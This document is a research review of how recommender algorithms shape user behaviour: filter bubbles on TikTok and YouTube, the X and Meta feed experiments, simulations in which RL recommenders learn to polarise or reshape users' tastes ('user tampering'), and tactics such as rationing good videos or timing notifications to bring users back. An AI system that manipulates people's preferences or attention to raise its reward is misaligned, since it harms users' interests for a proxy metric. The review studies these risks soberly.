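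Just over half of the videos (52%) counted as exploitation. Some of these matched by chance, since 20% of videos still matched when the researchers shuffled them between users. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that TikTok exploits users' interests in 30% to 50% of its recommendations. A slightly more careful correction gives about 40%, assuming that a fifth of the unpersonalised videos match by chance (0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.52).

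The average share levelled off after about the first hundred videos, which one would not expect if feeds kept narrowing. But this measure could miss some narrowing, because a feed that devotes 40% of its videos to one hobby gets the same score as a feed that divides that 40% among ten. The "exploration" label may also overstate how much TikTok explores, since it covers any video without a match, including hits that TikTok shows to nearly everyone.

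Vombatkere and colleagues report that liking videos and following accounts had the most influence on personalisation. The quarter of users with the most exploitation liked 14% of the videos they saw, compared with 3% for the quarter with the least. This comparison is partly circular, because the more videos a user likes, the more likely a later video is to match one of them and be counted as exploitation.

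Researchers can avoid this problem with bots whose behaviour they control. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier bot studies in January and February 2025 and found that watching time mattered most. They also requested their bots' data from TikTok under European privacy law. The records suggested that TikTok had ignored some of the bots' likes and follows, which could explain why the results differed from earlier work. The researchers also found that a different measure could lead to completely different conclusions.

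The length of a study also affects how narrow a feed appears. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that over short periods, TikTok users spent much of their time on a few clusters of similar videos. These clusters changed, so users saw a far wider range of topics in the long run. The recommended videos also had fewer likes on average as time went on, which suggests that TikTok moved users away from popular videos as it collected more data about them.

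Evidence from other short-video services is mixed. *PersonaAct* (2026) ran simulated users on new accounts at the Chinese video service Bilibili and found that the variety of recommended videos fell as the accounts interacted with the service. This is weak evidence of a lasting bubble, because a new account starts with no history and almost any personalisation will reduce the variety of its recommendations.

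*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) tracked real users for seven days. Its measure of filter bubbles stayed stable among people who watched at least three videos a day but rose among less active users. The measure compares how many categories users had interacted with, so less active users could appear to be in a bubble only because they had watched few videos.

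### Rabbit holes on YouTube

Critics of YouTube have made the stronger claim that its recommendations lead people step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. This "rabbit hole" requires a feed that is both narrow and increasingly extreme.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, used 100,000 automated accounts to test what YouTube recommends. It recommended videos that matched each account's politics, and for right-leaning accounts the share of such videos grew as they followed more recommendations. The recommendations didn't become meaningfully more extreme. The share from channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, grew but never exceeded 2.5%.

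Even so, about 36% of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation. The two figures are compatible. If each recommendation had an independent 2.5% chance of coming from a problematic channel, an account that received 20 would have about a 40% chance of encountering at least one.

Researchers can use automated accounts to isolate the algorithm's effect, because they control what each account watches. But unlike people, the accounts don't get bored or close the app, so the results show what YouTube offers to an account that follows a fixed rule, not what people watch.

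Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, studied the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable share of the people who watched news on YouTube, and the researchers found no evidence that recommendations were systematically leading people to those videos. What people watched on YouTube resembled what they read elsewhere on the web. But browsing records can't fully separate a user's taste from the algorithm's influence, because earlier recommendations may have helped form that taste.

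*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey of 1,181 Americans with records of their browsing in 2020. Most viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites, and YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who didn't subscribe. This is exploitation, because YouTube was giving subscribers more of what they had already chosen. It could still increase how much extremist content that small group watched.

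To estimate the effect of recommendations, researchers need to know what the same person would have watched without them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They gave several bots the same real user's viewing history. One bot then kept watching what the user had actually watched, while the others followed fixed rules to choose only from YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users, and the difference was largest for the users who watched the most partisan content.

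This finding and the earlier one, that automated accounts received more and more congenial videos, could both be right because the two studies make different comparisons. Haroon and colleagues compared later recommendations with earlier ones, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what people chose for themselves. Recommendations could become more partisan as an account follows them and still be milder than what a committed partisan would choose.

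These results also don't rule out a rabbit hole before 2019, because most of this evidence comes from after YouTube changed its recommender that year to reduce the spread of what it called borderline content. Results may also differ between services and subjects. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Bindas and colleagues (2026) found that TikTok generally reinforced an account's stance on polarising topics, but much more strongly for some topics than for others.

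Even if a service built a filter bubble, it might not change users' opinions quickly. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. They altered real YouTube recommendations so that some participants received a balanced choice of political videos and others a slanted one. The slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' policy views.

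Because Liu and colleagues chose the slant themselves, the experiments don't show how often YouTube creates such a feed. They also tested only brief exposure, which leaves open whether months of it would change people's tastes. The researchers point out that a study of feasible size can't detect very small effects, which would matter if they accumulated or applied to a billion users.

### Leaving a narrow feed

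A narrow feed does less harm if users can easily get out of it. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues switched partisan bots to moderate videos, YouTube's sidebar stopped reflecting the old preference within about 30 videos, whatever the bot had watched before. The homepage changed more slowly.

TikTok seems harder to redirect. In *When ‘For You’ Isn't for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective direct way for an account to reduce an unwanted topic, although TikTok makes the option hard to find. Once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the topic came to dominate many of their feeds again.

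The difference may come from what the accounts did rather than from the services. The YouTube bots kept watching something else, which gave the algorithm a new success to repeat. A user who only rejects a topic doesn't show the algorithm what to recommend instead, so the user's old record may still be its best basis for predictions.

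## Changing users so that they are easier to please

An algorithm can adapt to users by repeating what already works, but it could also raise engagement by changing them so that they respond more readily to whatever the service can supply. Researchers use the term "preference shift" for a change in what someone wants or responds to. The shift can be welcome, as when a feed of chess puzzles turns a casual viewer into a keen player, or unwelcome, as when someone who used to read posts from both political parties ends up clicking only on posts from one.

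### Russell's claim and its critics

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that making people more predictable is a better way for an algorithm to maximise clicks than showing them what they already like. People with extreme political views are more predictable, he wrote, so algorithms learn to push users towards the extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

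Predictable users bring more clicks because the algorithm chooses what they see. Suppose one user clicks on half of all left-wing posts and half of all right-wing posts. A hundred posts then bring 50 clicks, whatever the mix. Another user clicks on 90% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Their average interest in politics is the same, but the algorithm can show them only left-wing posts and get 90 clicks per hundred. Turning the first user into the second would gain the platform 40 clicks per hundred posts.

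Sceptics accept that a capable enough algorithm would change users to make them easier to please, but doubt that today's algorithms do. Changing what someone wants is hard, so the gain could easily be lost in random variation. It would also be much smaller than the gain from finding posts that already suit the person. Suppose one post raises a user's click rate from 10% to 10.1% over the next hundred posts. That adds a tenth of a click, but the number of clicks in a hundred posts typically varies by about three in either direction. A better match that raised the rate to 12% would add two clicks, twenty times as many.

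The objection about noise is weaker than it looks, because a platform can pool data from many users. By the usual sample-size formula, an experiment with about 14,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that tenth of a click, if everyone started with the same click rate. Large platforms have hundreds of millions of users. The point about simpler gains is stronger, at least until a platform has made most of the easy improvements.

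Russell's argument also overlooks that, even if the incentive to change users exists, an algorithm would probably learn to act on it only through long-horizon training or selection by A/B tests. Some apparent changes in taste are only changes in what people know. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel and watches all of it may have had the same taste for years.

### What counts as user tampering

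In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) made the worry testable. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so the algorithm can't distinguish them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A full description of the system therefore needs a variable for the user's interests, which the algorithm never observes.

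Kasirzadeh and Evans then draw a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The operators of the system intend the algorithm to earn its reward like this:

recommendation → user's recorded response → reward

But what people read can also change their interests, which gives a longer path:

recommendation → user's interests → later recorded response → reward

If the algorithm can affect a user's interests, and doing so would raise its expected reward, Kasirzadeh and Evans say that it has an "instrumental goal" to affect them. They use this to define two things:

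1. User tampering is *learnable* if the algorithm has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at some point.
2. An algorithm *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned in a world where recommendations had no effect on later interests.

Tampering is learnable if the algorithm has an incentive to change its users, and exploited if the algorithm pursues that incentive. Showing that tampering is exploited would be the strongest kind of proof that a system uses this strategy. Researchers can study users who don't react to what they read only in simulation, because they can't stop real people from being influenced.

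The definition covers more than manipulation. A music service might learn to space out a listener's favourite song so that she doesn't get sick of it. In a world where nobody got bored, the same training would have led it to repeat the song, so the service strictly meets the definition of exploiting user tampering. Training also involves chance, so two runs can differ in some situations for that reason alone, and a practical test would have to compare many runs.

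### A simulation with thirty recommendations

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It has a record of how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked. Each click earns one point, and the discount factor is 0.999, so the last post counts almost as much as the first. The five simulated users start with these chances of clicking:

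| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies their click rate for left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. The click rate can't go above 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists don't react. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018), who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

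The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts, which let it identify the user's type. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. It spent the second half getting clicks with left-wing posts, which the users now liked more. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped, and mostly gave centrists what they preferred. The same phases appeared with users whose click rates it hadn't encountered in training.

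A simpler calculation, using numbers invented for this report, shows why the middle phase increases engagement. Suppose a user clicks on 40% of the posts that match their politics and 10% of the opposed posts. Each opposed post they see raises their click rate for matching posts by 5 percentage points, up to 75%. One recommender shows only matching posts, and the other starts with seven opposed posts, just enough to reach 75%.

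| Posts shown so far | Clicks, matching posts only | Clicks, seven opposed posts first |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.80 | 0.70 |
| 13 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| 20 | 8.00 | 10.45 |
| 30 | 12.00 | 17.95 |

The recommender that starts with opposed posts breaks even at post 13 and finishes with about 50% more clicks. A short-horizon algorithm would never do this, because each opposed post loses 0.30 clicks when it appears. Below the ceiling, six matching posts make up for that loss. In an endless feed, showing an opposed post would be worthwhile if the discount factor per post were above 6/7, or about 0.86. The size of the reaction matters just as much, because if each opposed post added less than about one percentage point to the click rate, none would make up for its lost clicks within 30 posts.

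Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude recommender that chose sources at random for the first ten posts, then always used the source with the best click rate so far. It got roughly as much engagement as the trained one. They take this as evidence that training converges on tampering even when other policies do about as well. But around three of the ten random posts would have come from the opposing side, so the crude recommender also polarised its users a little. Its result therefore doesn't show how much engagement a recommender could get while leaving opinions alone.

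The paper infers exploitation from the pattern of recommendations, using the centrists as a partial control. Training a second recommender on users who never react would have applied the paper's definition of exploitation more directly. The paper uses Q-learning because, with enough experience, it provably finds the best policy. The neural-network versions that large services use, however, might settle on a harmless strategy before finding this one.

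Real polarisation might not require a middle phase of lost clicks either. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, seeing attacks from their own side was enough to make readers feel colder towards the other party. If such posts also made people click more on their own side's content, an algorithm could change its users without losing any clicks, and an outside observer could not distinguish this from ordinary matching.

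Someone could also reward a recommender directly for changing users' opinions. In a follow-up master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulated recommenders that were deliberately rewarded for manipulating users' political beliefs. He didn't claim that anyone does this now, or that current methods would make it possible.

### Making simulated users more predictable

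In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, users become keener on one side's posts. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation closer to Russell's original idea, because its users can become more consistent in what they choose. The simulation represents tastes and items as directions on a circle, and engagement is higher when the chosen item points the same way as the user's taste.

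All the users start with tastes near 130 degrees, but their choices are more consistent around 80 and 270 degrees. A number β sets how consistent they are. If a user has to choose between a perfect match, worth 1, and an unrelated item, worth 0, the chance of choosing the match is

e^β / (e^β + 1)

This is 73% at 80 degrees, where β is 1, and 98% at 270 degrees, where β is 4. The same two items therefore produce more engagement from a user with a higher β. Tastes can change in this model because people adopt tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, while partly keeping the ones they have. The algorithm influences their tastes by changing what they expect to see.

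The algorithm trained over a long horizon produced 7.49 units of engagement per user, compared with 5.71 for the one trained over a short horizon. It also moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The short-horizon algorithm changed tastes in the same way, but less.

Carroll and colleagues specify changes in users' tastes that they more or less trust, which they call "safe shifts", and flag any large departure from them, rather than trying to define a bad change. One safe shift is no change at all, and the other, which they call "natural", is the change that would have happened if the feed had been random. They then score how much users would have valued the items they chose if their tastes had followed each safe shift instead. The penalised versions of the algorithm add both scores to the reward, with the same weight as engagement.

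| Training | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the unpenalised long-horizon algorithm ended up choosing items that, judged by their original tastes, had no value to them on average. The penalty largely fixed this, but engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that drop as slight, though a company with A/B tests as sensitive as Kuaishou's might disagree.

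A real company can't look up its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose. The model ranked the unpenalised and penalised long-horizon algorithms in the right order, but it overestimated the unpenalised one's value by initial tastes, at 1.28 instead of the true −0.08. A company that relied on such a model would notice a problem but underestimate how bad it was. It's also debatable whether a random feed shows how people would change naturally, since without a recommender people search, subscribe and ask their friends.

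Both groups of researchers designed simulations that reward an algorithm for changing its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that makes polarised users click more, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge choosing a setup in which a long-horizon algorithm would act on its incentive. The results therefore show that standard training can find this strategy when it is rewarded, but not that the strategy would increase engagement among real people. Carroll and colleagues also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, which is much more cautious than Russell's book.

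### Tastes that drift without a plan

An algorithm may not need to plan ahead to make people easier to please. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study users whose tastes move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. As in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, tastes and items are directions, here with any number of dimensions. If p is the user's taste and q is the item, the user's rating is p·q, which runs from −1 for complete dislike to 1 for a perfect match. After each item, the new taste points in the direction of

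p + η(p·q)q

where η measures how impressionable the user is. Suppose a service keeps showing an item that the user mildly likes, with a rating of 0.5, and η is 0.1. The rating rises to 0.83 after ten showings, 0.97 after twenty and more than 0.99 after thirty. However long this goes on, the total shortfall compared with perfect ratings never exceeds about 4.5 points.

Maximising ratings is therefore almost trivial in this model. The service only has to find something that the user slightly prefers to its opposite, then keep showing it. It doesn't have to give up clicks or look ahead, and even a short-horizon algorithm's predictions would improve as the user came to match them. If many users start near the same item, their tastes all converge on it, a loss of variety that Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

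Showing each user the closest match doesn't prevent this. Someone whose taste lies between cooking and travel, but slightly nearer to cooking, would drift towards cooking if the service always chose the closest match. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a well-chosen random mixture of items can keep tastes roughly constant. This requires a catalogue that is varied enough and users who become less impressionable over time.

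Like Jiang and colleagues' feedback loops, this strategy depends on liked items becoming more appealing with exposure, but Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that very similar recommendations bore people instead. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes models like theirs, whose rules come from earlier literature, from models that learn the rules from data.

Learning about preference changes from real data doesn't automatically show whether the recommender caused them. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) tracks changes in which categories of book people chose. For one sampled user whose choices changed a lot, the model's internal description of the user changed most between the same periods as the choices did. This is evidence that the model can follow a shift, but the cause could have been a new baby, a new job or the end of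 a series. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* similarly notes that a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues learned a causal graph of preferences from data but focused mainly on outside causes. Separating the recommender's effect from other causes requires changing the feed at random.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, chosen at random. They ran the experiment without the company's help. Before the study, 76% of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

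Switching on the algorithmic feed made people use X more and moved some of their opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Party allegiance and feelings towards the two parties didn't change significantly.

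Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first hundred posts in both versions of their feed. The last column of the table gives the amplification relative to the chronological feed.

| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 |
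| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.22 |

The biggest change was the loss of news. The share of conservative posts rose by a few percentage points, and it rose more for Democrats than for others. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts Democrats saw in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. For Republicans and independents, the shares were 52.4% and 54.2%. Yet the opinion changes seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. The sample is too small to be sure of this, but the pattern suggests that an extra conservative post has more effect on someone already inclined to agree with it.

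People also changed whom they followed. After the study, 11.7% of those who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't. This also changed their chronological feeds, which the algorithm doesn't rank. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that these feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

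Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. If the effects had been symmetrical, opinions should have moved about 0.12 standard deviations to the left. They moved 0.02 to the right, which could easily be chance, and people kept following the same kinds of accounts. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people follow activists they discover through the algorithm and keep seeing their posts after it is switched off.

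This is plausible, but other explanations remain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and more of them used X for hard news. Reweighting the sample to remove such differences didn't change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that it can't correct for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. They also didn't switch anyone to the algorithmic feed and then back again. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press release, states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, but this is an inference from two different groups of people.

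### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

The earlier experiments on Meta's platforms tested only what happens when an algorithm is removed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election campaign. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and their exposure changed considerably. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

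Two other experiments in the same collaboration with Meta also left attitudes unchanged. One reduced what people saw from politically like-minded sources, and the other reduced reshared posts. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess, covers both. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, interpreted the collaboration's results as showing the limits of changing the feed to reduce polarisation.

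These findings don't necessarily conflict with the X experiment, where switching the algorithm off also had no effect. Most people in the Meta study had presumably used algorithmic feeds for years. If the algorithm had already influenced their opinions and their choice of accounts, a few months without it might not undo that. The Meta results therefore can't rule out an earlier effect, but they aren't evidence of one. Facebook may instead have influenced politics less than X did, or pushed different users in different political directions.

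Gauthier and colleagues point out that studies in which people left Facebook did find some political effects, such as reduced polarisation among people who deactivated their accounts in 2018. This fits the explanation based on follows, because people who deactivate lose the posts from accounts they follow as well as the ranking. But they also lose the advertisements, groups and arguments with relatives, so these studies are weak evidence about the algorithm itself.

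### Whether the algorithm sought the change

The X experiment is good evidence that a real feed algorithm changed some people's opinions, but it doesn't show that the algorithm chose posts because they would change opinions. To establish exploitation as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, one would have to know whether X would have shown different posts to people whose opinions couldn't change.

A simpler explanation is that the algorithm may simply be promoting posts that attract engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. An algorithm trained to predict likes and replies would promote such posts even if no reader's opinions could change. If activists' posts attract more engagement than newspapers' posts do, activists gain exposure and some readers come to agree with them, even if the algorithm isn't rewarded for changing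 opinions. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes training algorithms on the chance that a user will briefly engage with an item as common in the industry.

People at X could also have favoured conservative posts deliberately, and Gauthier and colleagues note that their results may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. The experiment can't distinguish that human strategy from one the algorithm learned. The researchers also didn't test whether the people whose opinions moved became more engaged as a result, so there's no evidence that the shift increased engagement.

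The size of the effect also makes it look unlikely that an algorithm would deliberately give up clicks now to change users' preferences. Someone who sees 30 posts a day sees about 1,500 in seven weeks. Suppose those posts together raised the click rate for matching posts by 5 percentage points, about as far as opinions on policy priorities moved. If showing one opposed post lost 0.30 clicks, recovering them would then take about 9,000 later posts, or 300 days of use. Treating survey answers as click rates is crude, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for 30 recommendations to be enough, as they were in the simulation. If posts that people already like also change their preferences, the algorithm has no lost clicks to recover, and a short-horizon algorithm could produce the shift without any training signal about it.

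The experiments measured political opinions, which may be among the hardest things to change about a person. It might be much easier for an algorithm to give someone a taste for serial dramas or a habit of watching short clips over breakfast, and none of these surveys would have detected such a change.

At least one group has designed a recommender around listening habits. *Impatient Bandits* describes a model by Maystre and colleagues that combines the chance that someone will briefly try an item with a forecast of its "stickiness", meaning how strong a listening habit they will form with it. The model is based on the hypothesis that recommendations help to satisfy people in the long run by creating these habits. The designers chose to reward a lasting change in what people do, which many listeners would probably welcome.

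## Timing and sequencing content to bring people back

An algorithm can give people reasons to come back by changing when they see items, without finding them better items or altering their tastes. A music listener, for example, may form a habit because she likes the songs or because the service keeps giving her a reason to return the next day. Only an algorithm that optimises over a long horizon can gain from creating such reasons.

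| Strategy | Data the algorithm needs | Reward that makes it pay | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing good items among dull ones | How many dull items in a row the user tolerates | Session length | A good video every so often, with filler between |
| Holding back a strong item | Signs that the user is about to leave, such as faster skipping | Session length | The best video arrives as the user is tiring |
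| Splitting content into series | Which videos continue others, and who returned for the next part | Return visits | Beginnings tonight, endings later |
| Timing notifications | How often the user opens the app with and without a prompt | Activity over days, minus a cost per message | Alerts at times when the user would have stayed away |
| Generous first sessions | The age of the account, and what brought earlier newcomers back | Retention of new users | Proven hits at first, more experiments later |

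### Spreading out the good videos

Suppose a service has three strong videos (S) that a user will love tonight and any number of dull ones (D), and she leaves after three dull videos in a row. If the algorithm shows the strong videos first, her session runs S S S D D D. If it puts two dull videos before each strong one, her session runs D D S D D S D D S D D D. Say a strong video is worth 3 to her and a dull one 0.5. Each video takes a minute, which would be worth 1 to her if she spent it elsewhere.

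| Order | Videos watched | Dull videos | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong videos first | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Strong videos spread out | 12 | 9 | 1.5 |

A session-length target favours the second order, which keeps her watching twice as long but gives her a third of the benefit. An algorithm that predicts only immediate responses would choose the first, because the strong videos score highest.

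Spreading out the strong videos is risky if the algorithm misjudges a user's patience. Suppose half of all users leave after two dull videos in a row. They would quit the second order after two minutes, before seeing a strong video. With a single dull video before each strong one, the impatient users watch 8 videos and the patient ones 9, an average of 8.5. If the algorithm can tell the two groups apart, it can keep the impatient users for 8 videos and the patient ones for 12, an average of 10. Holding back strong videos therefore increases viewing more when the algorithm has data on when each user tends to leave.

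The example also assumes that strong videos are scarce. A service with millions of videos probably has thousands that any given user would love, and its main difficulty is finding them. If so, most of the dull videos in a feed are failed guesses, and the algorithm has little reason to ration the good ones.

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) raises the possibility that TikTok's algorithm could choose better videos but mixes in some that people will skip, to keep them coming back. The researchers compare this to gambling. Their study covers 9.2 million views from 347 donated histories, apparently the same ones that Vombatkere and colleagues analysed. Users watched only 45% of videos to the end, and skipped 24% before a fifth of the running time had passed. The researchers say the skipping may instead happen because it is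 hard to predict what someone will watch, and they leave the question open.

A skipped video looks the same under either explanation, so telling them apart would require TikTok's own predictions, which would show whether the algorithm passed over videos it had scored higher. The order of views offers a weaker test. If 55% of videos fell short at random, five in a row would all fall short about 5% of the time, and an algorithm that gave bored users a better video would make such runs rarer. But runs also end early when users leave, so their rarity alone would be weak evidence of such an algorithm.

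### Series and first sessions

When a creator splits a story in two, the feed algorithm decides when the second part appears. Suppose a complete ten-minute story satisfies a viewer, who comes back 24 hours later, while the first half alone brings her back after 8 hours to look for the rest. An algorithm rewarded for minutes watched tonight would show her the complete story. One rewarded for short gaps between visits would do best to show her the first half and keep the second half out of tonight's feed. To do this, it only has to learn that people who watched one video tended to return early and finish another; it doesn't need to represent plots or suspense.

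This incentive is theoretical, and it has limits. The viewer can find the ending herself on the creator's page, and if she has to do that too often, she may stop watching first parts.

Rewarding retention can also favour showing newcomers the best content first. If an experimental video lowers a newcomer's chance of returning by 2 percentage points but a regular user's by only 0.1, the algorithm would show the newcomer videos that have already proved popular and postpone its experiments. However, it also has the most to learn from experimenting with newcomers, because they have no history.

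*Counting How the Seconds Count* found that the longer someone uses TikTok, the fewer likes its recommended videos get on average. This is consistent with TikTok deliberately showing newcomers a run of hits, but any algorithm might start with hits when it has no data on a user. The donated histories are slight evidence against a deliberate strategy, because the share of videos that people watched to the end hardly changed over their first 120 active days. If TikTok had shown them unusually appealing videos at first, that share should have started high and fallen. However, better personalisation could have hidden such a fall by making up for the loss of the hits.

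### When to send a notification

Notifications are the best-documented case of an algorithm learning when to act. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the reinforcement learning platform that Facebook built for its own products. The paper's main example is a system that decides whether to send someone a push notification.

Facebook's earlier notification system predicted how likely a person was to click on a notification and how likely the notification was to lead to a meaningful interaction. It combined these predictions into a weighted sum, much like a ranking score. This method gave full credit for a click even if the person would have opened Facebook anyway, and it missed effects that appeared long after the decision about whether to send the notification.

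The replacement treats the notifications that one person might receive as a sequence, and for each one it chooses to send or drop. It earns reward for the person's later interactions and activity on Facebook, and pays a penalty for every notification it sends. A neural network estimates Q, the total future reward to expect from each choice. The rule is:

send if sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold

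The sigmoid function turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning that sending and dropping are equally good.

Suppose Ann has a 60% chance of opening the app this hour without a notification and 65% with one, while Ben has a 5% chance without and 20% with. Ann is also more likely to tap on the notification, so a system that targets likely clicks would notify her before Ben. But if each visit adds 1 to a score and each notification subtracts 0.08, notifying Ann lowers the expected score by 0.03, while notifying Ben raises it by 0.07. A system that maximises this score would notify only Ben, interrupting whatever he was doing.

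Learning over a longer period can also lead the algorithm to send fewer notifications. If Ben finds them annoying and switches them off, Facebook loses every later chance to notify him, so Q(send) should fall. Facebook's engineers still added the penalty per message, which suggests they didn't rely on the algorithm to learn the full downside of pestering people.

They also used a controller that kept adjusting the threshold so that the new system sent and dropped notifications in roughly the same proportions as the old one. Any gain must therefore have come mostly from choosing better whom to notify and when. In an A/B test, the new system performed about the same as the old one at first, then overtook it as it retrained each day on data it had generated. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions but give no figure.

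Another version handled notifications to people who run Facebook pages. Earlier models had made these administrators more active, but had always lowered the quality of the notifications, as measured by, for example, how often people clicked on them. The new model trained on several weeks of data and raised daily, weekly and monthly measures of activity without lowering quality. Optimising for longer-term results therefore seems to have made this system less of a nuisance, at least by Facebook's own measure of quality.

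It's less clear that the push system learned anything about sequences. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, reinforcement learning adds nothing to an ordinary score if a user's present state doesn't help predict the next one. Facebook's improvement could have come largely from comparing "send" with "drop", which a model that looked only one step ahead could also do. The paper on the push system is eight years old, so it's poor evidence about how Facebook times notifications now.

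### Rewarding a quick return

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to the feed itself in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. Their system, which Kuaishou had fully launched by then, trains on how soon people come back. Public evidence that live feeds learn from what users do after they leave is generally lacking, and this system is an exception.

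If T₁ is the time between the end of this visit and the start of the next, T₂ the gap after that, and so on, the system tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.95 per visit, so a gap fourteen visits ahead counts about half as much as the next one. For someone who opens the app several times a day, fourteen visits take a few days. The discount doesn't apply within a visit, so the first videos get as much credit for a quick return as the last ones. The system also receives separate rewards for watch time and interactions, because a signal that arrives only once per visit is hard to learn from.

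Each time the app requests videos, the system chooses eight weights between 0 and 4 for predictions such as watch time, likes, comments and follows. The user gets the six videos with the highest weighted scores. On X, the company sets such weights, whereas here an algorithm sets them for every request. Its inputs include what the user did in the previous three requests, so it could learn, for instance, to put more weight on watch time after a few weak videos. It cannot directly hold back a particular video until later.

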